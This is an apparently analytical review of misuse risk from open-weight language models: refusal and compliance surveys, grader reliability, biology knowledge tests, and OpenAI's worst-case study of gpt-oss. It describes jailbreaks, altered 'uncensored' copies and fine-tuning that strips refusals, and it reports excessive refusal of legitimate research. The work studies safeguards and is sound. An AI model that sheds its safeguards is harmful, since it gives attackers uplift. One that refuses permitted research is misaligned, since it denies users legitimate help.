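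*Propaganda or Science* makes a similar point about biological weapons. It argues that if other obstacles account for 99.9% of the difficulty, a language model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. This adds up the difficulty of the steps, but the chance of overall success comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step. The model in the example therefore makes success 1.8 times as likely however hard the other steps are, although the absolute gain is smaller when they are harder.

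Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological weapons. They divide the work into six stages and classify the barriers at each. Information is the main barrier at the planning stage. At several later stages, the barriers are physical or come from the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. Large gains in information may therefore barely change the overall chance of success while the later stages remain hard. They also find that existing tests concentrate on the stages where language models help most.

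Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made much the same argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at later stages. They based their conclusion that language models posed no immediate risk on trials with models that are now several generations old, but their point that information is only an early step does not depend on those trials.

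The simple product can also understate the risk. A person who can choose between several routes through a stage needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting through is:

p(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If a stage has three routes that each have a 10% chance of success, the stage has a 27% chance of success. Anterola and colleagues think that at least two of their six stages may work like this, but they call this judgement contested.

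A model may also help with more than one step. Suppose the 0.01 in the example comes from two practical steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success. If the model raises both to 0.2 and the information step to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 3.6%, about seven times the original 0.5%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on a similar argument from Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically in 2020 that making several steps easier raises the chance of success by effectively shortening the chain. ESM3 is a protein design model, not a chatbot, and the paper's claim that it could make four of seven steps easier is a subjective judgement.

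Anterola and colleagues expect the practical barriers to weaken as AI systems begin to guide and automate laboratory work. They cite several recent examples, none of which demonstrates a complete weapon, and conclude that the difficulty of the physical steps provides only temporary protection and needs monitoring.

The chances also depend on who is trying. Suppose a specialist has a 20% chance of completing the practical steps, and a model raises their chance of completing the information step from 95% to 97%. Their chance of overall success rises by 0.4 percentage points. If the model raises a novice's chance of completing the information step from 30% to 90%, but the novice has only a 0.01% chance of completing the rest, their chance of overall success rises by just 0.006 points. It would take about 67 novices per specialist to produce as many additional successes. A screenshot that would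 impress a novice may therefore matter less than a small correction that only a specialist would notice.

For biological weapons, nobody can replace these invented numbers with measured ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes to check a risk model against, so any estimate for a stage is expert judgement. This includes a sceptic's very low figure for the practical steps.

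### The information is on the internet anyway

The most common objection to a screenshot is that a search engine would have found the same thing. If so, premise 4 is false, and the model has added nothing. Early research was open to the same objection. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not tell how much of the students' progress was due to the chatbots.

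One reply is that public material can still be hard to use. A search may return a dozen documents that disagree, omit steps or assume training the reader lacks. A model can combine them, correct a misunderstanding and fit the explanation to what the reader already knows. *Propaganda or Science* quotes a version of this argument from a 2023 paper by Sandbrink. He suggests that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding that may have hampered the weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The essayist replies that this is speculation and that Sandbrink leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines.

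The reply also depends on the model combining its sources correctly. If the model mixes incompatible methods, the reader is worse off than with a good textbook, and a novice is least able to notice the mistake.

Tutoring is a stronger reply, because a document cannot respond when a reader gets stuck. A local model will explain the same point repeatedly, at any hour, and the user doesn't have to give a reason for asking. Sceptics answer that people can also learn from videos, online forums and practical classes, and that some skills are hard to explain in words. Sandbrink gives the example of how to hold a pipette, and says it is an open question how much such skills matter in biological research. A tutor's value shows only over many questions and attempts, so a single answer is poor evidence for both this reply and the objection.

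A third reply concerns motivation. Somebody with a half-formed plan may find that a chatbot takes it seriously, helps to settle doubts and makes the work look achievable. This can increase risk without improving the person's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues calculate risk as:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the expected harm from a success. If 100 people try and each has a 0.5% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.5. Raising the chance to 0.9% increases the expected number to 0.9, and so does encouraging another 80 people to try at the original 0.5%. Those extra attempts raise the expected number even if the information was already online. Sandbrink also expects more attempts if AI assistants make laboratory work seem easier. The essayist asks why chatbots would create that impression when instructional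 videos and textbooks have not. Only evidence about people over long conversations with chatbots could settle whether they do.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework for marginal risk that can test the objection. They applied it to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stress that those six studies do not by themselves show that open models increase the risk, though this does not make their analyses wrong.

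Measurements of marginal risk sometimes show that open models add considerable risk. Kapoor and colleagues found this for open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but the new models made them much easier to create without special skills, and victims had already been harmed. A harm that is already possible can become much more common when it becomes easy. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but that judgment may no longer hold. Anterola and colleagues report that by April 2026 a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had discovered a software vulnerability autonomously.

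*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* includes an estimate that open-weight models above a certain level of ability would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. It puts Covid-19's death toll at around 30 million, so the added risk would amount to at least 30,000 expected deaths a year. The 0.1% is a personal estimate, and one commenter thought it was too low.

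*Propaganda or Science* accepts this kind of calculation but argues that it should include the benefits of open models. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the essay argues, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. The two writers differ partly because this essay considers a much smaller attack than the pandemic the other writer has in mind.

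## Surveys of refusal and compliance across many models

Researchers use systematic surveys to find out how often a model complies. They fix a set of prompts before testing starts, send every prompt to every model several times under the same settings, and score the responses by the same written rules. This produces a compliance rate with a margin of error. The rate measures only whether the model answers, which is the first step toward harm, though some surveys also check what the answers contain.

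### How a survey produces its figures

All the main tests in Bugaud's June 2026 survey ran on local models. The survey covered seven subjects, from human trafficking to surveillance, with 20 scenarios for each. Bugaud wrote two prompts per scenario, one from a user who wants to identify the harm and protect people from it, and one from a user who wants help committing it. Five models answered every prompt three times, giving 4,200 responses. The compliance rates are based only on the 2,100 responses to requests for help committing harm, 300 for each subject.

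Reading that many responses by hand is slow, so Bugaud used a language model, Gemma 3 27B, as an automated grader. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for the harmful guidance it gave, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rescored a sample of 140 responses. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

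κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Bugaud's graders agreed on whether a response complied 94.9% of the time, and the reported kappa of 0.90 implies that they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. Their scores for harmful guidance matched exactly only 63% of the time but were nearly always within one point of each other.

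The two graders could agree on a score and both be wrong. No human checked the scores, which Bugaud considers the study's most significant limitation. One grader, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five models tested, so it graded its own answers.

Three answers from one model to the same prompt tend to be alike, so 300 responses contain less information than 300 unrelated ones would. Bugaud therefore calculated the confidence intervals with a clustered bootstrap. A program groups the responses on a subject into 100 pairs of one model and one scenario. It then draws 100 pairs at random, putting each back before the next draw, and recalculates the compliance rate. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The intervals were about 1.4 times as wide as they would have been if every response had been independent.

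The intervals may still be too narrow, because this method treats five models' answers to the same scenario as unrelated. Each subject has only 20 scenarios, and another researcher might have written easier or harder ones.

### Subject, model and threshold

Compliance ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking (95% interval 10.0% to 20.0%) to 85.7% for surveillance (79.7% to 91.3%). Bugaud also recalculated the rates with a looser and a stricter threshold.

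| Subject | Score of 2 or more | Score of 3 or more (main measure) | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 88.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |
| Science fraud | 75.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Labour abuses | 66.7% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| Election interference | 40.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Environmental crime | 34.0% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Corruption | 45.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Human trafficking | 23.7% | 14.7% | 1.7% |

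Raising the threshold by one point cuts the trafficking figure from 14.7% to 1.7%, so the same responses could be reported as a compliance rate of about one in seven or one in sixty. The effect on labour abuses is almost as large, because nearly nine in ten of the compliant answers scored exactly 3. Surveillance has the highest rate at every threshold, so the broad contrast between subjects does not depend on which threshold Bugaud chose. The choice does affect the order of the subjects in the middle, where labour abuses rank below election interference at the strictest threshold.

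Bugaud then estimated how much of the variation in the scores came from each source. The subject of the request accounted for 36% and the model for 15%. Differences between scenarios on the same subject accounted for another 26%, and the remaining 24% came from particular models responding unusually to particular scenarios. The subject of a request was therefore a better predictor of the response than the model was. Mistral Nemo complied with 27% of trafficking requests and 100% of surveillance requests. Llama 3.3, the strictest of the five models overall, never helped with environmental crime but helped with surveillance about half the time. Responses also varied widely within the subject of labour abuses, where the models never helped to exploit migrants but complied with 84% of requests to monitor workers.

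The 36% applies to this selection of subjects. Bugaud chose subjects to differ in how far the law covers them, which probably increased the variation between subjects. Requests on the subjects with low compliance also tended to name the crime in plain legal terms, so some of the apparent effect of subject may come from the wording.

Weapons were not among the seven subjects. The four subjects with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies had the lowest compliance. Weapons might have similarly low compliance, but seven subjects are too few to establish a rule, and Bugaud does not claim that a new subject would fall within the observed range.

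Bugaud put the same scenarios to five closed models through Copilot, with the provider's filters in place, and the pattern partly reappeared. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Science fraud and surveillance again had the highest rates, and most other rates were zero.

### The counter-terrorism pilot

Another survey, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026), does cover weapons. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models, or about 90 per model. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse listed by the organisation. Each test was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more compliance than the pilot recorded.

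The models fully refused 57% of the requests. Hedged compliance (a warning followed by the content) made up another 15% and was the largest category apart from refusal. Graders who stopped reading at the warning would have reported a refusal rate of 72%. Keyword scoring, such as the Anti-Defamation League's, can produce the same error when it counts a stock apology as a refusal.

The testers wrote versions of each request with the same technical content but different stated purposes. Compliance was 17% when the user openly intended harm and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The 17% figure is a poor guide to what a malicious person would get, since they have no reason to announce their purpose. A local model also cannot check who is asking. Yet a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to refuse more real researchers or help more people who say they want to hurt someone.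 Because compliance differs between versions, the overall rate depends on how many prompts of each version the testers include.

Results also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. For weapons, the explosives figure is more relevant than the overall average, which includes many requests of other kinds.

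The average also includes two altered copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving them out would reduce the share of responses that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%. Among the remaining models, Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with another open-weight model, MiniMax, close behind. Whether a developer publishes the weights is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds as released.

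### Comparing answers with a web search

The pilot's main claim is that almost a third of responses gave meaningful uplift. Software ran web searches equivalent to the prompt to collect what a competent person might find in a similar amount of time, and a grader assessed what the model's answer added. For content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the assessment also had to cover accuracy. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave detailed content that the graders judged accurate.

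This is more informative than a refusal rate because it tests the objection that everything is already on the internet. But it measures the extra information in a text rather than how much that text helps a person, since nobody tried to use the answers.

The size of the difference also depends on the search. If the software stops early or uses poor search terms, an ordinary answer will appear to add a great deal. A search may also miss material in textbooks or specialist forums that a determined person would find. The comparison therefore can't show that the information was not publicly available, only that one search did not find it in a limited time.

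The count of 15 models also needs some caution, because a model is included if just one of its answers qualifies. To use invented numbers, if a model gives 30 relevant answers and the grader has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. This chance grows with the number of prompts. Each model's share of qualifying answers would be easier to interpret.

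The organisation presents its figures as lower bounds because the prompts were simple. That is reasonable for compliance, since repeated attempts and jailbreaks would usually raise it, but less convincing for uplift, because a weak search or a lenient grader could make the figure too high.

### How far to trust an automated grader

Automated graders are much better at recognising refusals than at recognising harmful help. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models at a temperature of zero and collected over 7.1 million responses. Most of the prompts concerned hate speech or were harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, so the study provides little direct evidence about weapons. Two graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

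The graders' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, where 1 is a perfect match, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. On one set of hate-speech prompts, the Llama grader's estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11%, while the Qwen grader's was 1.12%. Most disagreements involved responses with disclaimers or indirect help, a category that includes hedged compliance.

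This correlation is much lower than the kappa of 0.90 in Bugaud's survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, because kappa compares verdicts on individual responses and the correlation compares rates for whole models. Most of Al Hasan and Biswas's models had harmful compliance rates close to zero on most of the prompt sets, so a few disputed responses could change their order considerably. Surveys of rare behaviour are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of grader.

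Al Hasan and Biswas also report that a human reviewed 50 cases in which the graders disagreed, and agreed with the Llama grader in 47 and the Qwen grader in 41. The two figures cannot both be right if the graders disagreed in all 50 cases, because the human could then have agreed with only one grader in each case. The check is therefore weak evidence that either grader is accurate.

Simple rules can work well when the only question is whether a model refused. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three grader models to score responses about protein design. A rule that searched for refusal phrases agreed with the panel on 97.3% of a sample of 150 responses, and in all four disagreements it missed a hedged refusal that the panel had caught. The result does not carry over to every model, since Kadadekar's keyword rule and grader disagreed widely about a version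 of Mistral 7B.

Using a hosted model as a grader can also make a survey of open-weight models depend on a provider's rules. Agarwal, who audited Kimi K3, sent biology questions and model responses to OpenAI's service. OpenAI then revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use, though this did not spoil the results.

### Measuring detail as well as compliance

A grader can also score how much relevant detail an answer contains. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does this for what was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding a filter, which avoids the uncertainty about hosted copies that affects many surveys.

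The testers gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent the requests with and without a jailbreak, choosing the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Graders recorded whether each response fully complied, and a separate score measured how many of the keywords listed for that question appeared in the response, as a share of the list. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses. A jailbreak can therefore get a model to reply without making the reply more useful, which a compliance rate alone would not show.

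By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 longer tasks that asked it to write working attacks for known software flaws, with no openly malicious framing. Ten tasks are too few to estimate its refusal rate precisely. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the request isn't framed in an obviously malicious way. This fits the counter-terrorism pilot, in which the stated purpose also made a large difference.

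GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Neither score measures whether the answers were correct. The American models ran with their public filters on, so the comparison shows what users of each product would encounter but does not separate the effects of refusal training from those of filtering. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it did not test altered copies.

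Agarwal's audit included a fixed set of 313 adversarial prompts, on which a lower score means greater resistance. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.048 and 0.032, while the closed models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.053 and 0.203. The open-weight models therefore resisted at least as well as the closed ones on this test, though the result applies only to this set of prompts and to unaltered models.

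### Counting and testing altered copies

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tried to count the altered copies on Hugging Face. A program searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", then excluded models that do not generate text. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads in total.

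These totals overstate the variety of altered models. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which may also match models whose refusals are intact. The same altered model can appear many times at different levels of quantization, and one account held 1,593 of the repositories. Download totals also do not measure the number of users, since one person may download a file repeatedly. NPR's later count of over 6,000 was lower than this one, probably because the two used different search terms, so the difference does not show a decline.

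The census is more useful for showing that many altered copies can run on home computers. More than half of the repositories included files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run easily on a gaming graphics card.

The researcher then tested 20 altered models and five originals on unsafe prompts about subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. The altered models complied 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 18.8% for the originals. Larger altered models did not consistently comply more often than smaller ones. Because the averages do not compare each model before and after alteration, some of the difference may come from which models were in each group.

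A single grader model scored the responses, with some manual inspection. It counted vague replies with no real guidance as partial compliance, which raised the compliance figure. Nonsensical responses and errors counted as refusals, which lowered the figure and could make a copy damaged by the alteration appear safer than a working one. The study's averages do not show which choice had more effect. The altered copies in the counter-terrorism pilot complied more often, at 89% and 100%, but there were only two of them and the prompts were different.

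### When refusing more is not safer

Like the Anti-Defamation League's score, a survey that uses only harmful prompts gives a good score to a model that refuses everything. To detect this, researchers add harmless prompts and measure excessive refusal, the share of those prompts that a model declines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam refused or redirected most harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones.

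Al Hasan and Biswas measured both kinds of error on the same models. These are some of the results from a set of prompts called OR-Bench, using the Llama grader:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

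Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 had low rates of both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, which is too wide to support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its harmful compliance. The individual cases are better evidence, because they show that frequent refusal does not guarantee safety and that a safe model need not refuse often.

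*RefusalBench* makes the same point with biological research, which is closer to weapons. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group repeats one protein design task with three targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. All 141 requests have a legitimate research purpose. Another 15 prompts are openly harmful requests that any well-trained model should refuse. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models at a temperature of 0.7.

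| Model | Human proteins: refused | Most restricted targets: refused | Openly harmful requests: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

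Refusal rates across all the research prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. These rates alone are not a reliable way to rank the models by safety. Kimi K2.6 would rank first, but it refused almost as many questions about human proteins as about the most restricted targets. Gemini and Nemotron would rank near Llama, with rates of 7.8% and 2.7%, but they refused most of the openly harmful requests, while Llama refused one in 75.

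Weidener and colleagues prefer a measure called Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate for human proteins from the rate for the most restricted targets:

J = refusal rate (most restricted) − refusal rate (human proteins)

Grok 4.20 has the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranks seventh by overall refusal. Kimi K2.6 scores 0.038. J can also fall when a rising refusal rate suggests progress. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most restricted targets. By version 4.7, refusals for human proteins had risen from 32.9% to 76.6%, so J had fallen from 0.671 to 0.234.

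J also has a weakness, because it counts refusals of research on restricted targets as correct. Some of that research is legitimate, since scientists who develop treatments for dangerous diseases have to study dangerous organisms. Gemini has a low J of 0.13, but it answered most research questions and refused nearly all of the openly harmful ones, which may be what its developer intended. Its refusal rate for openly harmful requests minus its refusal rate for human proteins is 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. Which model looks better therefore depends on a judgement about whether models should refuse dual-use research.

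Half of the 18 leading models in the test also gave a substantial number of partial answers to questions about the most restricted targets. The 18 exclude Llama, which Weidener and colleagues treat as an open-source comparison. Partial answers helped with the task but left out important elements and added caveats, whereas hedged compliance in the counter-terrorism pilot supplied the content in full after a warning. Partial answers made up 15.8% of all *RefusalBench* responses and hedged compliance made up 15% of the pilot's, but the similarity is coincidental because the two categories are defined differently.

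Llama 3.3 was the strictest of Bugaud's five models and the most permissive of the 19 in *RefusalBench*, so a model's rank in one survey may have little bearing on its rank in another. The two surveys differed in subject and in system prompt. Bugaud used no system prompt, whereas Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful biology research assistant and should answer "as completely as possible". When they tried other system prompts on a smaller set of questions, refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models they tested varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.

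Kimi K2.6's top rank in *RefusalBench* may be due more to a provider's filter than to the model, because Weidener and colleagues ran all their tests through public online services. CAISI tested Kimi K2.6 without adding a filter, and reports that the other Chinese models in its comparison answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2, which answered more often than the American models. Agarwal's results for Kimi K3 also support this explanation, since Moonshot's own service returned nothing for 93% of harmless biology questions. Someone running Kimi K2.6 on their own hardware would therefore probably get far fewer refusals than its rank suggests.

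## Whether the answers are right, and what a model can do without refusals

If a test measures only refusals, a confident wrong answer counts as compliance, and a knowledgeable model that refuses looks harmless. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b, the version that fits on a gaming graphics card, on about four thousand short factual questions without internet access. The model answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% wrongly, so it declined only about 2%, and a compliance rate would have counted nearly all of its responses as answers. Technical instructions require both reasoning and recall of specific facts. The same model scored 71.5% on a set of PhD-level science questions, which suggests that it reasons much better than it recalls specific facts.

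The larger gpt-oss-120b refused to answer a set of long written questions about biological threats and scored about zero. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the human experts' 20%. Any test of what an open-weight model could contribute therefore has to measure its knowledge separately from its refusals.

### How a knowledge test is built

Researchers measure a model's knowledge by giving it questions that specialists have written and checked, then comparing its score with that of human experts. The questions usually cover topics related to the hazardous task rather than the task itself. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), for example, covers knowledge that someone would need before or alongside the dangerous part. This lets researchers share the questions without publishing weapons instructions. Models also seldom refuse such questions,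 so the score mostly reflects what they know. But readers must assume that a model that scores well on the related topics would also be right about the hazardous one.

The scoring rule has a large effect on the results. WMDP's chemistry questions offer four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. Several of SecureBio's tests are stricter. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. A random selection has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

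In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models or colleagues. Their scores probably understate what experts achieve at work, where a scientist can spend days on a failed experiment and ask colleagues for help.

Refusals can still distort a knowledge score, because a refused question usually counts as wrong. The developers of Beam corrected for this on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with written answers:

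accuracy excluding refusals = accuracy / (1 − refusal rate)

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%, so its corrected accuracy was 39.8%. If a model mostly refuses the hardest questions, the correction makes it look better than it is. For WMDP, the developers avoided this problem by using software to pick whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability, so the model didn't have to write an answer and couldn't refuse. Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions this way, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

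A model can also score well because it has memorized the test questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that results can overstate a model's ability when the questions resemble its training data. This risk is greatest for public tests such as WMDP, so some newer tests use questions that aren't online.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to carry out laboratory methods and work out why an experiment has failed, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models in science, gives the main figures. The test had 322 questions, some with images. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists.

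The strict scoring makes the difference look larger. Suppose every question had six statements, and a person judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. That person would get 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the questions right. Someone who judged 87% of the statements correctly would get about 43%. These totals are close to the real ones, so a gap of perhaps nine points on single statements can nearly double the final score. o3 also failed to give a completely correct answer to more than half of the questions. Its result is still impressive, but the test was written, and only laboratory trials can show whether such knowledge helps anyone do laboratory work.

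The human score used for comparison has changed between versions of the test, so a claim that a model "beats the experts" means little without the version. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, for example, uses an earlier set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score was 40%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and open-weight models now do very well on this kind of question. The Beam developers tested 13 of them, including their own, on four SecureBio tests:

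| Test | Questions used | Human reference | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models scored above the human reference on the pathogen test, where the lowest score was 48.3%. On the virology test, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%.

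These virology scores can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8%, because the Beam developers used a revised test and left out the 172 questions that need images. The order of the models is also uncertain. If the 107 questions are a sample of those the test could have included, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about nine points either way. That is far too small to explain the gap between the leading models and the experts.

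### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Most knowledge tests use a model as its developer released it. In August 2025, before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried to find the most that a capable attacker could get from gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could make the model dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, and whether its release would give people more than existing models already did.

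That standard is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. The standard concerns how much a model helps people, but the study relied on test scores and included no trial with people.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained further copies for cybersecurity and, with a web browser, for biology.

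The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The cybersecurity tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

#### Biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own:

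| Test | What it covers | Expert scores | gpt-oss-120b after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% and 80% | between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% and 54% | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | below the experts |

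On tacit knowledge, the model beat the lower of the two expert scores but not the higher, so the result depends on which one is used for comparison. The lower score, 63%, is that of an expert who did better than 80% of the group. The higher score comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, which pools their knowledge. OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about the 54% score on ProtocolQA. The model card describes it as the consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile.

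The further-trained model did one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, it couldn't be distinguished from any of the three. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original gpt-oss and the further-trained copy were significantly better than the other open-weight models.

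SecureBio's tests produced similar results. On average, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The comparison doesn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio had finished.

Wallace and colleagues gave the other open-weight models no further training, so the study understated what an attacker could do with them. It also probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them, and a smaller lead supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little.

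Another safeguard is to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology material. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Halving the material therefore had no obvious effect, although stricter filtering might.

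#### Cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity tests included contests in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. Further training slightly raised gpt-oss's score on the professional-level contests, but the change was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on any of five simulated computer networks, and none did without hints.

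The biology gains had come mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither helped here, because the original model had never refused these tasks and browsing rarely found anything useful. The model usually failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly. They modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as:

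P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for the tendency of attempts at the same task to fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the same as the earlier one for repeated prompts. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level contests. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on someone else's live system.

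#### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after the further training. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but judged that it did not add significantly.

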